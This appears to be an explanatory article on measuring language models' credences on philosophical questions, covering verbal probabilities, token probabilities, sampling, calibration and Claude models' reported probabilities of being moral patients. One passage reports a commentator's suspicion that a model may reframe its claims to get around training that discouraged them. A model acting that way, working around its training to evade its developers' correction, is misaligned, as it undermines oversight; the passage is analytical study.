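# Measuring language models' stated credences on philosophical questions

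## What is measured when a model is asked for a credence

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers and statisticians developed the idea to describe people's beliefs. Researchers now also attribute credences to large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of that work concerns philosophical questions about free will, the existence of God, consciousness and the status of morality.

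Suppose a researcher wants to know a model's credence in moral realism, roughly the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The researcher could ask for a percentage, and the model might write "65%". The researcher could instead ask "Is moral realism true? Answer Yes or No" and, rather than use the reply, look up the probability the model computed for "Yes" before replying, which might be 0.80. Or the researcher could ask the yes-or-no question in 100 separate conversations, let the model reason in writing before each answer, and count the "Yes" answers. There might be 93.

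These results (65, 80 and 93 percent) come from one model and one question, but they do not conflict, because they measure different things. The written figure is a *stated probability*, which many papers call verbalised confidence. The probability of the word "Yes" is a *token-level probability*. The share of "Yes" answers over repeated runs is a *sampling frequency*. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) draws the same distinction with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. Read literally, the first two techniques give a model a credence of 75% that David Fincher directed it if the model writes "75%" or gives the answer "True" a probability of 75%. The third gives a credence of around 95% if the model names Fincher in 95 of 100 independent trials.

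Treating any of these numbers as a credence requires a further inference, and philosophers still dispute whether language models have attitudes such as belief at all, according to the survey article *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Empirical researchers often use a less demanding notion of belief. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) say that a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one helps to explain and predict its behaviour.

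### Degrees of belief and choosing a side

Much of what people know about models' philosophical views comes from asking the models to pick a position. A January 2025 forum post, *how different llms answered philpapers 2020 survey*, did this with questions from the PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers conducted among professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. The post's author asked five models how they would answer the questions "if you had opinions on them". GPT-4o favoured the view that a priori knowledge, which does not depend on experience, exists.

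A yes-or-no answer leaves out how firmly the model holds the position. One model might have a credence of 0.55 in a claim and another 0.99, and both would answer yes. If both then read an argument against the claim, their credences might fall to 0.45 and 0.60. Only the first model's answer would change to no, although the second model's credence fell nearly four times as far.

Asking a model many times to pick a side does not necessarily reveal its credence. A person with a credence of 0.6 in moral realism who must answer yes or no has good reason to answer yes every time, since yes is the likelier answer. The sampling frequency would then be 100 percent. In *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024), the research organisation FAR.AI counted a model as more certain of an action the more reliably it chose that action, however confident or hesitant the answer sounded. By that standard,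 a model that writes "I am quite unsure, but yes" in every run is fully certain. Frequency measures how settled the choice is, which is a legitimate thing to measure and may be the most useful one for some purposes, such as predicting what a model will do.

A stated probability of 0.5 could follow from evenly balanced arguments, from having no view, or from thinking the question is badly posed, and the number alone doesn't show which. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, sorted a model's replies about moral realism and similar questions under four headings: affirms, denies, uncertain and depends. Replies of the last kind, such as "it depends what you mean", have no obvious place on a scale from 0 to 1.

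### How a model produces its answer

The way a language model writes helps explain why the numbers differ. A model works on *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called *sampling*. It adds that token to the sequence, feeds the longer sequence back into the model, and repeats the process several hundred times to produce a paragraph.

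The user can tilt the lottery. Before the model arrives at probabilities it computes a raw score for each token, and a setting called *temperature* governs how the scores become probabilities. If token *k* has score *x<sub>k</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, then, as Keeling and Street set out, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 gives likely tokens a larger share of the probability, and a temperature above 1 evens the shares out. In the earlier example, the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 at temperature 1. If "No" has the remaining 0.20, the probability of "Yes" rises to 0.88 at a temperature of 0.7 and to 0.94 at 0.5, and falls to 0.67 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Yes" approaches 1. The model itself is the same at every temperature. Another common setting, top-p sampling, restricts sampling to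 the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 at temperature 1, that set contains only "Yes", so "No" can never appear.

This makes Keeling and Street cautious about sampling frequencies, since a credence should belong to the model and not to the settings a user chooses. They suggest that the least arbitrary choice is a temperature of 1, the value typical in training, with no tokens cut off. Under those settings, the sampling frequency of a one-word answer is a noisy estimate of its token-level probability and converges to it over many runs. If the true probability is 0.80, the frequency over 100 runs will typically be within about four percentage points of it.

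When a model reasons before answering, the token probability of "Yes" in a single run differs from the share of runs that end in "Yes". Each run produces a different argument, which has usually settled the answer before the model states it. The probability of "Yes" at that point may be 0.99 in one run and 0.01 in the next, while 70 percent of all runs end in "Yes". The uncertainty is in the reasoning, so measuring the token probability at the last word of a single run misses it.

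A stated probability is also sampled text. The model that wrote "65%" had some probability of writing "60%" or "70%" instead, so a single report is one draw from a range of possible reports. (The probability of the token "65" is a different matter again. If it is 0.4, that means the model would write "65" in about four runs out of ten, and it has no direct bearing on moral realism.)

Each of these probabilities depends on the preceding text, so a model has no single probability for a given answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured this dependence in five open models on four sets of factual questions. They held each answer fixed and compared the probability of its tokens after different opening texts. The mean probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had produced the answer and also asked for a probability.

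Developers can place a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the user often cannot see, before the conversation. They may use it to assign the model a *persona* (a role or identity). Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested several one-sentence personas, including "You are a philosopher."

A model's stated credences also depend on its stage of training. In *pre-training*, developers adjust the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents, so it might follow a question about moral realism with a plausible essay or a list of further questions. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. For Llama 3.1, an open model, Meta trained the base model on example replies, used a second model trained on human preferences to select among candidate replies, and then trained directly on comparisons between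 preferred and rejected replies. When a post-trained model writes "65%", the figure may partly reflect what philosophers have written and what human raters prefer in an assistant's answer.

A model's stated credence depends on the prompt, the scale, the answer format, the settings and the averaging, so it makes sense to treat this whole *elicitation method* as the instrument. A figure reported without its method is hard to interpret.

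### Calibration and the missing answer key

For most probability judgements, we can find out afterwards which instrument did better. If a weather forecaster announces a 30 percent chance of rain on 100 different days and it rains on about 30 of them, the forecasts were *calibrated*, which is one sense in which forecasts can be good. If it rains on 50, the forecaster's "30 percent" was too low. A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the standard long-run definition along these lines: of the events to which a forecaster assigns 30 percent, 30 percent occur.

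Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one rainy day after a forecast of 30 percent is little evidence about whether the forecaster is calibrated. Calibrated forecasts can also be unhelpful. If it rains on 30 percent of days in a town, a forecaster who says 30 percent every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to take an umbrella.

Researchers apply the same test to language models by asking questions with known answers. They collect the answers to which a model assigned about 80 percent and count how many were right. They can also use these counts to compare elicitation methods. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compares two methods on multiple-choice questions. The first rescales the model's probabilities for the four answer letters to sum to 1, and the second has the model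 write a number from 0 to 100. In the paper's preliminary experiments, the answer-letter probabilities were consistently better calibrated, though earlier studies had found that the better method varies with the model and the task.

A model's credence in moral realism cannot be checked against an observed outcome, as a rain forecast can. One could collect 100 philosophical claims to which a model gives 65 percent, but checking its calibration would require knowing how many of them are true, and nobody knows that. If the model's stated probability is 65 percent and its token-level probability is 80 percent, there will never be an outcome to test which is more accurate.

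One substitute for an answer key is the majority view among philosophers, but using it would measure agreement with the profession, which has been wrong before. The other is to find out which methods do well on questions with known answers and then trust them on questions without. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes an ambitious version of this idea from Carl Shulman, which is to build several highly capable AI systems that reason in different ways, see which does best in mathematics, science and forecasting, and ask that one the philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the plan is promising but concedes that philosophy may require something the tests don't measure, such as the right starting intuitions. The same doubt applies on a smaller scale. Good calibration on trivia is a reason to place some trust in a method, but nobody can check how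 much of that trust should carry over to metaethics.

### What can be checked without one

Repeatability is the easiest property to test. Balani and Panda put twelve questions to a Gemini model 30 times each, in fresh conversations at a temperature of 0.7. They reduced each reply to its core claim, converted the claims into numerical vectors that represent meaning, and computed the average similarity over all pairs of replies to a question. Their instability score is 1 minus that average. Moral realism scored 0.197 and free will 0.181, compared with 0.063 for a calculus problem. Questions about the model's own experience, asked after a prompt directing the model to attend to its own processing, scored between 0.295 and 0.384.

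The model gave broadly similar replies about moral realism each time. But its replies when checking a piece of computer code scored 0.187 for variation, almost as high as for moral realism, although it got the check right in all 30 runs. Some of the measured variation must therefore come from phrasing rather than from differences in the answer itself. A model that wrote "65%" every time would be perfectly repeatable whether or not 65 percent was a sensible figure.

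If stated probabilities, token-level probabilities and sampling frequencies rose and fell together across many questions, that would be a reason to think they reflect a common source. We can also check *coherence*, whether a set of probabilities follows the rules of probability, without knowing the right answers. A model that gives 65 percent to moral realism in one conversation and 50 percent to its denial in another has made a mistake, whether or not moral realism is true, because the two should add up to 100 percent. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, since consistent views can still rest on bad starting points.

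Models' stated credences can also be compared with people's views, but the percentages may measure different things. If 60 percent of philosophers accept a view, that figure is a share of people, and each of them may be nearly certain that the view is true or that it is false. A model's answer of "60%" may express its own uncertainty or reproduce the split of opinion among philosophers.

### Why anyone wants the numbers

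Stated credences matter partly because people ask chat assistants about God and morality, and the replies convey a level of confidence as well as an answer. In Claude's constitution, a published statement of how the model should think and behave, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also writes there of "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions", while describing metaethics as unresolved. Nobody could verify that such uncertainty is calibrated in Dawid's sense, so the phrase is better read as a demand that confidence match the strength of the arguments.

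Others expect models to do philosophical work themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), warns that AI systems will face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them. Bentham's Bulldog rates current models' answers as better than those of most undergraduates but worse than those of doctoral students. Anyone who gives such a system an ethical problem would want to know which positions it starts from and how readily it would give them up.

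Developers might also train models on their stated credences. They can reward a weather model with a scoring rule, a formula that compares its probabilities with whether it rained. Moral realism has no comparable outcome to check, so the reward has to come from somewhere else. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade models on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reach the conclusion the grader favours. Graders would then not need an answer key, but the proposal does not settle whether a model that has reasoned well should state a credence of 65 or 80 percent.

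## Asking the model to state a probability

The most direct way to get a credence from a language model is to ask for a number. This works with any chat assistant, since it needs no access to the probabilities inside the model, and the model can reason about a hard question before it answers. The difficulty is that many small choices in the prompt can affect the figure. A prompt that makes those choices openly might read:

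> Consider this claim: "Some moral claims are true, and their truth does not depend on what anyone thinks or feels about them."
>
> How likely is this claim to be true? Use a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), where 50 means it is as likely to be true as false. Give your own estimate, not the share of philosophers who accept the claim.
>
> First set out the main arguments on each side in at most 200 words. Then write a final line with "Probability:" followed by a whole number. If you think the question has no sensible answer, write "Probability: none" on that line and explain why in the sentence before it.

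### From a claim to a figure

The prompt spells out the claim because "moral realism" has more than one meaning. Some philosophers use it only for views on which moral truths are independent of everyone's attitudes, and others use it more loosely. Suppose a model would state 50 percent for the strict claim and 80 percent for the loose one. If the prompt said only "moral realism" and the model interpreted it each way half the time, its average answer would be 65 percent, which isn't the probability it would state for either claim.

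The prompt has to say whether the scale is a percentage or a decimal between 0 and 1, because a reply of "1" means near-impossibility on the first and certainty on the second. It also has to label the ends of the scale. In preliminary tests for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, a study of probability words, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) found that models sometimes reversed the scale, giving higher numbers to less likely events, so they added definitions of 0, 50 and 100. Whole percentages are coarse at the extremes, where a credence of one in a thousand has to be rounded to 0% or 1%.

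The request for arguments comes before the request for a number because a model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence only a number that follows it. Petridis and colleagues compared numbers given alone with numbers given with a short explanation. With explanations, most models' answers varied less from run to run, but the models differed more from one another. However, the answer template put the number before the explanation, so a model that filled it in order, without reasoning privately first, gave its number before explaining it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) had two OpenAI models reason before answering questions about everyday scenes. The weight on answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent fell from 13.3 to 8.7 percent in one model and from 18.0 to 10.7 percent in the other.

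Next, a program has to extract the number from the reply. If it takes the first number it finds, it will record 2 from "There are 2 main considerations", and replies such as "60–70%" or "about two in three" need their own rules. Having the model end its reply with a line in a fixed format avoids most of these errors.

Some replies contain no number. If the researcher drops them, the average covers only the runs that produced one. Suppose 60 of 100 runs give probabilities averaging 70 percent, and the other 40 give none. If a firmer prompt had produced an average of 50 percent in those 40, the overall average would be 62 percent. But a firmer prompt may also replace "this question is confused" with "50", which looks like a balanced judgement about a clear question. The simplest remedy is to allow a non-numerical answer, as the prompt above does, and to publish the share of runs that gave one.

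Finally, the researcher repeats the question in fresh conversations, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and averages the results. If *n* runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the uncertainty of their mean is roughly

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 25 runs and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the mean is 3 points. The spread is worth reporting alongside the mean, since a model that answers "20" in half its runs and "80" in the other half averages 50, a figure it never gave. Repeating the question also doesn't remove the effect of its wording, which can shift every run in the same direction.

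### Spreading probability over rival answers

On questions with known answers, single stated probabilities tend to be too high. According to Jhang's review of earlier work, Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that most were between 80 and 100 percent and most were multiples of 5. One possible cause of the high probabilities is that a model asked for both an answer and a probability focuses mainly on the answer it has chosen, so researchers have tried prompts that introduce alternative answers.

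Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared three such formats. The model gave either one answer with a probability, its two best guesses with a probability for each, or all the possible answers with probabilities that had to sum to 1. In the third format, the researchers took the most probable answer as the model's answer. All the questions had answer keys. Three question sets were multiple-choice, two of them medical and one on academic subjects generally, and two were open-ended.

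The table shows the calibration error on the multiple-choice sets. This is the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability and the share of answers that were right.

| Model | One number | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 39.3 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.3 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 14.3 |

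Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the four, answered 54 percent of the questions correctly under the one-number prompt. If nearly all of its 42.5-point error was overconfidence, as seems likely, its average stated probability was about 96 percent. Asking for the full distribution roughly halved the error but barely changed the share of correct answers, so the gain came from better probabilities. An error of 14 to 20 points is still large.

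Much of the benefit came from requiring the numbers to sum to 1. When Wang and colleagues removed this requirement, GPT-4.1's error on the multiple-choice sets rose from 13.6 to 22.3 points. When they then rescaled the unconstrained numbers to sum to 1, the error fell to 10.9 points. On open-ended questions, however, rescaling made the numbers worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 67 percent of the time with rescaling, compared with about 72 percent when the model itself made the numbers sum to 1.

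The open-ended prompts also needed a "none of the above" option. Without it, the models had to divide all the probability among the answers they had thought of, and Qwen3-4B's error on those questions rose from 33 to 50 points. Jhang notes that Qwen3-4B was worse calibrated when it gave a full distribution than when it gave a single number on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, where the possible answers are hard to list in advance.

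A philosophical question can take the same form. Philosophers often sort views on free will into compatibilism (we have free will even if earlier events determine our actions), libertarianism (we have free will, and earlier events do not determine our actions) and the view that we have no free will. A model asked about each view separately might state 70, 25 and 30 percent. These sum to 125, and rescaling turns them into 56, 20 and 24. A model asked for a distribution has to resolve the inconsistency itself. But the researcher then has to supply or approve the list of options, and the list may influence the result. If a model with no firm view tends to give each option an equal share, splitting compatibilism into two versions would raise compatibilism's total from a third to a half.

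Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, ask a model for prices instead of probabilities. The model states the most it would pay for a ticket that is worth $1 if a given answer is correct and nothing otherwise. The idea comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who treated a probability as a fair price for a bet. Someone whose prices for a complete set of rival answers add up to more than $1 would be certain to lose money by buying every ticket. The prompt therefore requires the prices to add up to exactly $1, and a program repeats the request until they do. The bet is harder to interpret for moral realism, because nobody could ever establish which ticket pays. Repeating the request also discards the replies that break the rules, and a researcher may want to know how common those are.

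The same paper has a prompt that helps distinguish the possible reasons for a stated 50 percent. In response, the model gives a lower probability, the smallest it considers plausible, and an upper probability, the largest it considers defensible. A model might write 48 to 52 percent if it treats the arguments as well understood and evenly balanced, or 10 to 90 percent if it has little basis for an estimate. The width of the range measures how unsettled the estimate is. When a question has several rival answers, Yang and colleagues use 1 minus the sum of the answers' lower probabilities as an upper limit on how much remains unsettled. For example, if the lower probability is 0.40 for moral realism and 0.25 for its denial, that limit is 0.35.

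They asked for ranges because ordinary confidence scores often failed to separate ambiguous questions from clear ones, and stayed flat when extra examples made the models' predictions more accurate. That seems a good reason to ask for ranges in philosophy, where questions are often ambiguous and evidence is hard to weigh, although the findings come from question-answering and pattern-finding tasks.

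### Several estimates of one probability

Researchers can also ask the model for several estimates of the same probability, with a weight for each. A model asked about moral realism might write 20, 40, 60, 70 and 80 percent, with weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.15. They can then take the estimate with the largest weight (70), the weighted average (60) or the plain average (54). The weighted average is the most natural credence, since it uses everything the model wrote. The spread of the estimates roughly indicates how firm that credence is.

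Jhang compared this format with a single number in 15 combinations of models and ways of running them. The questions concerned ordinary scenes. Wet ground and open umbrellas, for example, suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that inference. Human annotators had marked whether each new fact should raise or lower the probability, but nobody knows the correct probability itself, so these questions resemble philosophical ones more than trivia questions do.

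With five weighted estimates, answers of exactly 0 or 100 percent became rarer in every set-up, by between 6.5 and 39.1 percentage points. This matters because endpoint answers leave no room for learning. By Bayes's rule,

$$\text{odds after evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{strength of the evidence}$$

where the odds are the probability of the claim divided by the probability of its denial, and the strength is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. A model that sincerely stated a probability of 0 for theism could not, if it followed the rule, raise that figure after any argument. In practice an endpoint answer is more likely to be a rounded figure or a habit than an unshakeable conviction, but a researcher who starts from 100 percent still cannot measure whether a supporting argument had any effect.

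Asking for weighted estimates instead of a single number can make the stated probabilities move less after a new fact. On average, they moved in the expected direction in all 15 set-ups, but the movement ranged from 13.7 points smaller than with a single number to half a point larger. In 14 of the 15 set-ups, the estimate with the largest weight moved most, the weighted average less and the plain average least. Averaging tends to pull answers towards the middle, so it will produce fewer extreme answers whether or not the extremes were mistaken.

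The case for using these formats in philosophy is indirect, because the gains in accuracy came from factual and medical questions. Jhang does not judge whether the models in the everyday scenes moved too little or too much, because the annotators had marked only the direction.

### Probability words

Like people, chat assistants seldom speak in percentages unless asked. A researcher might therefore let the model answer with a word such as "unlikely" and convert it to a probability afterwards, but this works only if the word has a stable numerical meaning.

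Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign a probability to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", ten times per model. They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. As a group, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly the expected values. They rated most of the other expressions higher than people did. The biggest gap was for "possible", at about 51 percent for the models and 37 percent for people. People disagree about that word more than about most of the others, with some placing it near zero and others near 50 percent.

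"Unlikely" and "improbable" seemed to shift upwards more than "likely" and "probable", but the difference averaged only about two points when the models gave a bare number and was not statistically significant when they also gave an explanation. The paper treats the difference as suggestive. On one measure, the models were more consistent than people. If "unlikely" is the mirror image of "likely", the values for the two words should sum to 100. The sum fell short by about 4 points for the models and 15 for people.

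These words had no claim attached. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belém and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement they took to be true. If the same happens in philosophy, a model inclined towards moral realism would give "possibly" a higher number in "moral realism is possibly true" than in "moral realism is possibly false". Converting the words with a fixed table would then hide part of the model's opinion. Asking for the number directly avoids the conversion. Words are most useful for studying how models talk when nobody has asked for a number.

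### What Claude models state about their own moral status

The best-documented stated probabilities on a philosophical question come from Anthropic. When it releases a Claude model, the company publishes a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and behaviour. Several cards from 2026 include the probability that the model gives to being conscious, or to being a *moral patient*, something whose experiences or interests matter morally in their own right. The figures are:

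| Model | Claim | Procedure | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | It is conscious | Autonomous investigation, number of runs not given | 15–20% |
| Opus 4.8 | It is a moral patient | Manual interviews | 20–50% |
| Mythos 5 | It is a moral patient | Three manual interviews | 10–35% |
| Mythos 5 | It is a moral patient | Automated interviews | 24% (mean) |
| Opus 5 | It is a moral patient | Automated interviews | 41% (mean) |
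| Opus 5 | It is a moral patient | Three manual interviews | 15–35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | It is a moral patient | Three manual interviews | 25–35% |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the February 2026 card. Anthropic writes that the model gave this figure "under a variety of prompting conditions" and was unsure about the figure's source and validity. The same card describes three pre-deployment interviews, but the figure did not come from them. The model suggested in those interviews that it deserved some moral weight, and Anthropic reports no percentage from them.

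It is tempting to line up 15–20, 24 and 41 percent and conclude that successive Claude models have grown more convinced of their own consciousness. The figures cannot support this, because the lowest concerns consciousness and the others concern moral patienthood. Write *C* for "the model is conscious" and *M* for "the model is a moral patient". Then

$$P(M) = P(M \mid C)\,P(C) + P(M \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

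Suppose two models both assign a 20 percent probability to a model being conscious and a 90 percent probability to a conscious model being a moral patient. For a model that isn't conscious, one assigns a 7.5 percent probability of being a moral patient, and the other assigns about 29 percent. Their overall probabilities that the model is a moral patient are then 24 and 41 percent. The whole difference comes from their answers to the ethical question of whether something can matter morally without having experiences.

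These inputs are invented, but Anthropic explains the real gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 similarly. In the July 2026 Opus 5 card, it attributes the model's higher figure to a greater readiness to claim that moral patienthood may not require conscious experience. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects instead that if training has discouraged the model from claiming consciousness in Anthropic's assessments, it may talk about moral patienthood to get around that training. A researcher could test both explanations by asking each model for P(C), P(M | C) and P(M | not C) separately and checking which of them differ between the models.

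Anthropic ran about 25 automated interviews with Opus 5 on each of 41 opening questions, around a thousand in total, but the mean of 41 percent presumably rests on the small fraction that concerned moral status. The interviewer, itself a model, varied its style, persona and follow-up questions. For Mythos 5, Anthropic reported about 40 interviews per question in June. The Opus 5 card gives both means without a range or standard deviation. If each came from 25 estimates with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their difference would be a little under 6 points. A gap of 17 points would then be about three standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce.

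Yet the gap almost disappears in the manual interviews, where Mythos 5 stated 10–35 percent and Opus 5 stated 15–35. For these interviews, Anthropic gave the model internal documents, technical papers and a draft of the system card, and let it question a researcher. Anthropic suggests that Opus 5 may have anchored on the figures for Mythos 5, since it had read that model's card. Mowshowitz calls this "stacking the deck". The model may also have rightly lowered its estimate because it had better information. Interviews with the same documents but without the earlier model's figures would help distinguish these explanations. With three interviews per model, the ranges for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 overlap too much to show a trend in either direction.

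According to the Mythos 5.1 card, from September 2026, Anthropic put fixed questions to versions of the model saved during post-training, and 30 percent of the answers about moral patienthood leaned towards yes. This figure is a share of answers, not a probability the model stated, so it did not have to match the 25–35 percent that the finished model gave in interviews.

The models qualify nearly everything they say about themselves. In the automated interviews, Mythos 5 said in 99 percent of responses that it could not verify whether its introspection had any access to its underlying computation. Opus 5 called its own reports unreliable in 96.9 percent of responses, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 89.8 percent. The three models' cards describe this hedge differently, so the apparent decline may mean little. Opus 5 also said in 74.1 percent of responses that it might be answering positively only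 because of its training, and Mythos 5.1 said this in 93.9 percent.

Anthropic considers the concern about training valid but does not count the models' mention of it as evidence that training has distorted their reports. It thinks the models may raise the concern because their training data discusses it. All three instances of Mythos 5.1 that read a draft of this argument objected to it. In any case, the warning appears in almost every response, so it does not help readers decide which responses to trust.

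In its manual interviews, Mythos 5 repeatedly said that its estimate did not draw on any privileged view of its own workings, and it cited Anthropic's research on its internals as evidence instead. On that account, a probability of 24 or 41 percent is a judgement about published findings and philosophical arguments, one that an outside reader of the same material could also make.

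## Reading a probability from the model's output distribution

To measure a token-level probability, a researcher asks a yes-or-no question and reads the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" before sampling begins. The two seldom add up to exactly 1, because other tokens get some of the probability, so the usual practice is to *normalise*, which means dividing by their sum:

$$P_{\text{norm}} = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

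Suppose the prompt is "Is moral realism true? Answer Yes or No". "Yes" and variants such as "yes" receive a total probability of 0.60, "No" and its variants receive 0.30, and all other tokens receive 0.10. The normalised probability of "Yes" is 0.60/0.90, or 0.667. The researcher then reverses the options ("Answer No or Yes"), and each answer receives 0.45, which gives a normalised probability of 0.5. The average over the two orders is 0.583. One query per order is enough because the researcher reads the probabilities before any token is sampled.

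Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, used the probability of "Yes" to measure how eight open models answer questions about consciousness, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" They also asked negated versions and versions about humans and about language models in general. The models attributed sentience to humans but denied having it themselves. Because a token probability only measures how likely a model is to write that token, Kaiser and Enderby also trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which answer it treats as true. The classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

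Normalising assumes that the other tokens don't matter. In the example they matter little, because the result would have been 0.70 if the missing 0.10 had all gone to "Yes" and 0.60 if it had all gone to "No". But suppose "Yes" receives 0.02, "No" receives 0.01, and "I", the start of "I don't take a position on this", receives 0.97. The normalised probability is again 0.667, although the model would decline to answer in nearly every run. The amount of probability discarded is therefore worth reporting. It was tiny in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026), where the two permitted answers received between 98.4 and 99.99 percent of the probability on average in each of five models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) uses both the raw and the normalised probability of the chosen answer, which lets readers see the difference.

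### Answers longer than one word

For an answer of several tokens, the model's probability is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens, as *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) sets out. If *c* is the prompt and the answer consists of tokens *w*<sub>1</sub> to *w<sub>n</sub>*, then

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid c) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(w_j \mid c, w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})$$

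Long answers do badly under this formula whatever their content. Three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. The product is also the probability of one wording. "Compatibilism", "I lean towards compatibilism" and "We have free will even if determinism is true" all compete for the probability of a single view. What a researcher wants is the sum over every wording *s* that expresses the view:

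$$P(\text{view} \mid c) = \sum_{s \text{ expresses the view}} P(s \mid c)$$

An answer can be worded in too many ways to list. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated the total probability of an answer across its wordings. They collected many replies to a question and had a second model reduce each to a short answer, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as the same.

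Another solution is to show the model an answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced this technique at Anthropic. Applied to moral realism, their format would look like this:

> Question: Do moral truths depend on what people think?
>
> Proposed answer: No, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them.
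>
> Is the proposed answer:
> (A) True
> (B) False
>
> The proposed answer is:

The probability of "(A)" is called *P(True)*. The proposed answer can be any length, because the model's verdict on it is a single letter.

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly without post-training. On a large collection of true-or-false questions, the biggest model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. The model had more trouble judging its own answers. With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability it assigned to its answer being true, was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved it. This is hard to do in philosophy because the examples must be similar questions with known answers.

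They also replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell, and even the biggest model chose the new option too rarely. If current models have the same bias, a low probability for an option such as "the question is unclear" would be weak evidence that the model treats the question as clear.

### Averaging over numbers

Token probabilities can also sharpen the measurement of a stated probability. Just before the model writes a percentage, it has a raw score *f<sub>i</sub>* for each number *i* from 0 to 100. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to state their confidence, converts these scores into probabilities *q<sub>i</sub>* that sum to 1. A researcher can then take the average:

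$$q_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{100} e^{f_j}}, \qquad \text{expected value} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} \frac{i}{100}\, q_i$$

If the model gives "50" a probability of 0.2, "60" 0.3, "70" 0.4 and "80" 0.1, the expected value is 64% and the standard deviation is about 9 points. A single reply would most likely be "70%". The calculation is simple only if each number is one token. If the model writes 64 as "6" and then "4", the probability of 64 must be calculated with the product formula.

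The average seems to be more informative than the most likely number. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models judge which of two texts people preferred. The mean of the model's distribution was more accurate than its most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. The mean can reflect a slight preference when the most likely scores are tied. However, it is still an average of stated probabilities, unlike the 0.583 for "Yes".

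### Estimating hidden probabilities from samples

Some companies don't let outsiders see token probabilities, so Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude. For the other commercial models, they saw only the most likely tokens: five for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, eight for Grok 4.1 and twenty for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If "No" is missing from such a list, the researcher knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one shown. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) also points out that the interfaces give probabilities only along the reply that the model actually produced.

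When the probabilities are hidden, the researcher can ask the question *M* times and count. If *m* of the replies choose an answer, the estimate and its approximate standard error are

$$\hat{p} = \frac{m}{M}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{M}}$$

The standard error formula fails when all the sampled answers are the same. Ten "Yes" answers out of ten give a standard error of zero, yet a model that answers "Yes" with probability 0.74 would produce that result about one time in twenty. Small samples therefore cannot distinguish a model that usually answers "Yes" from one that always does.

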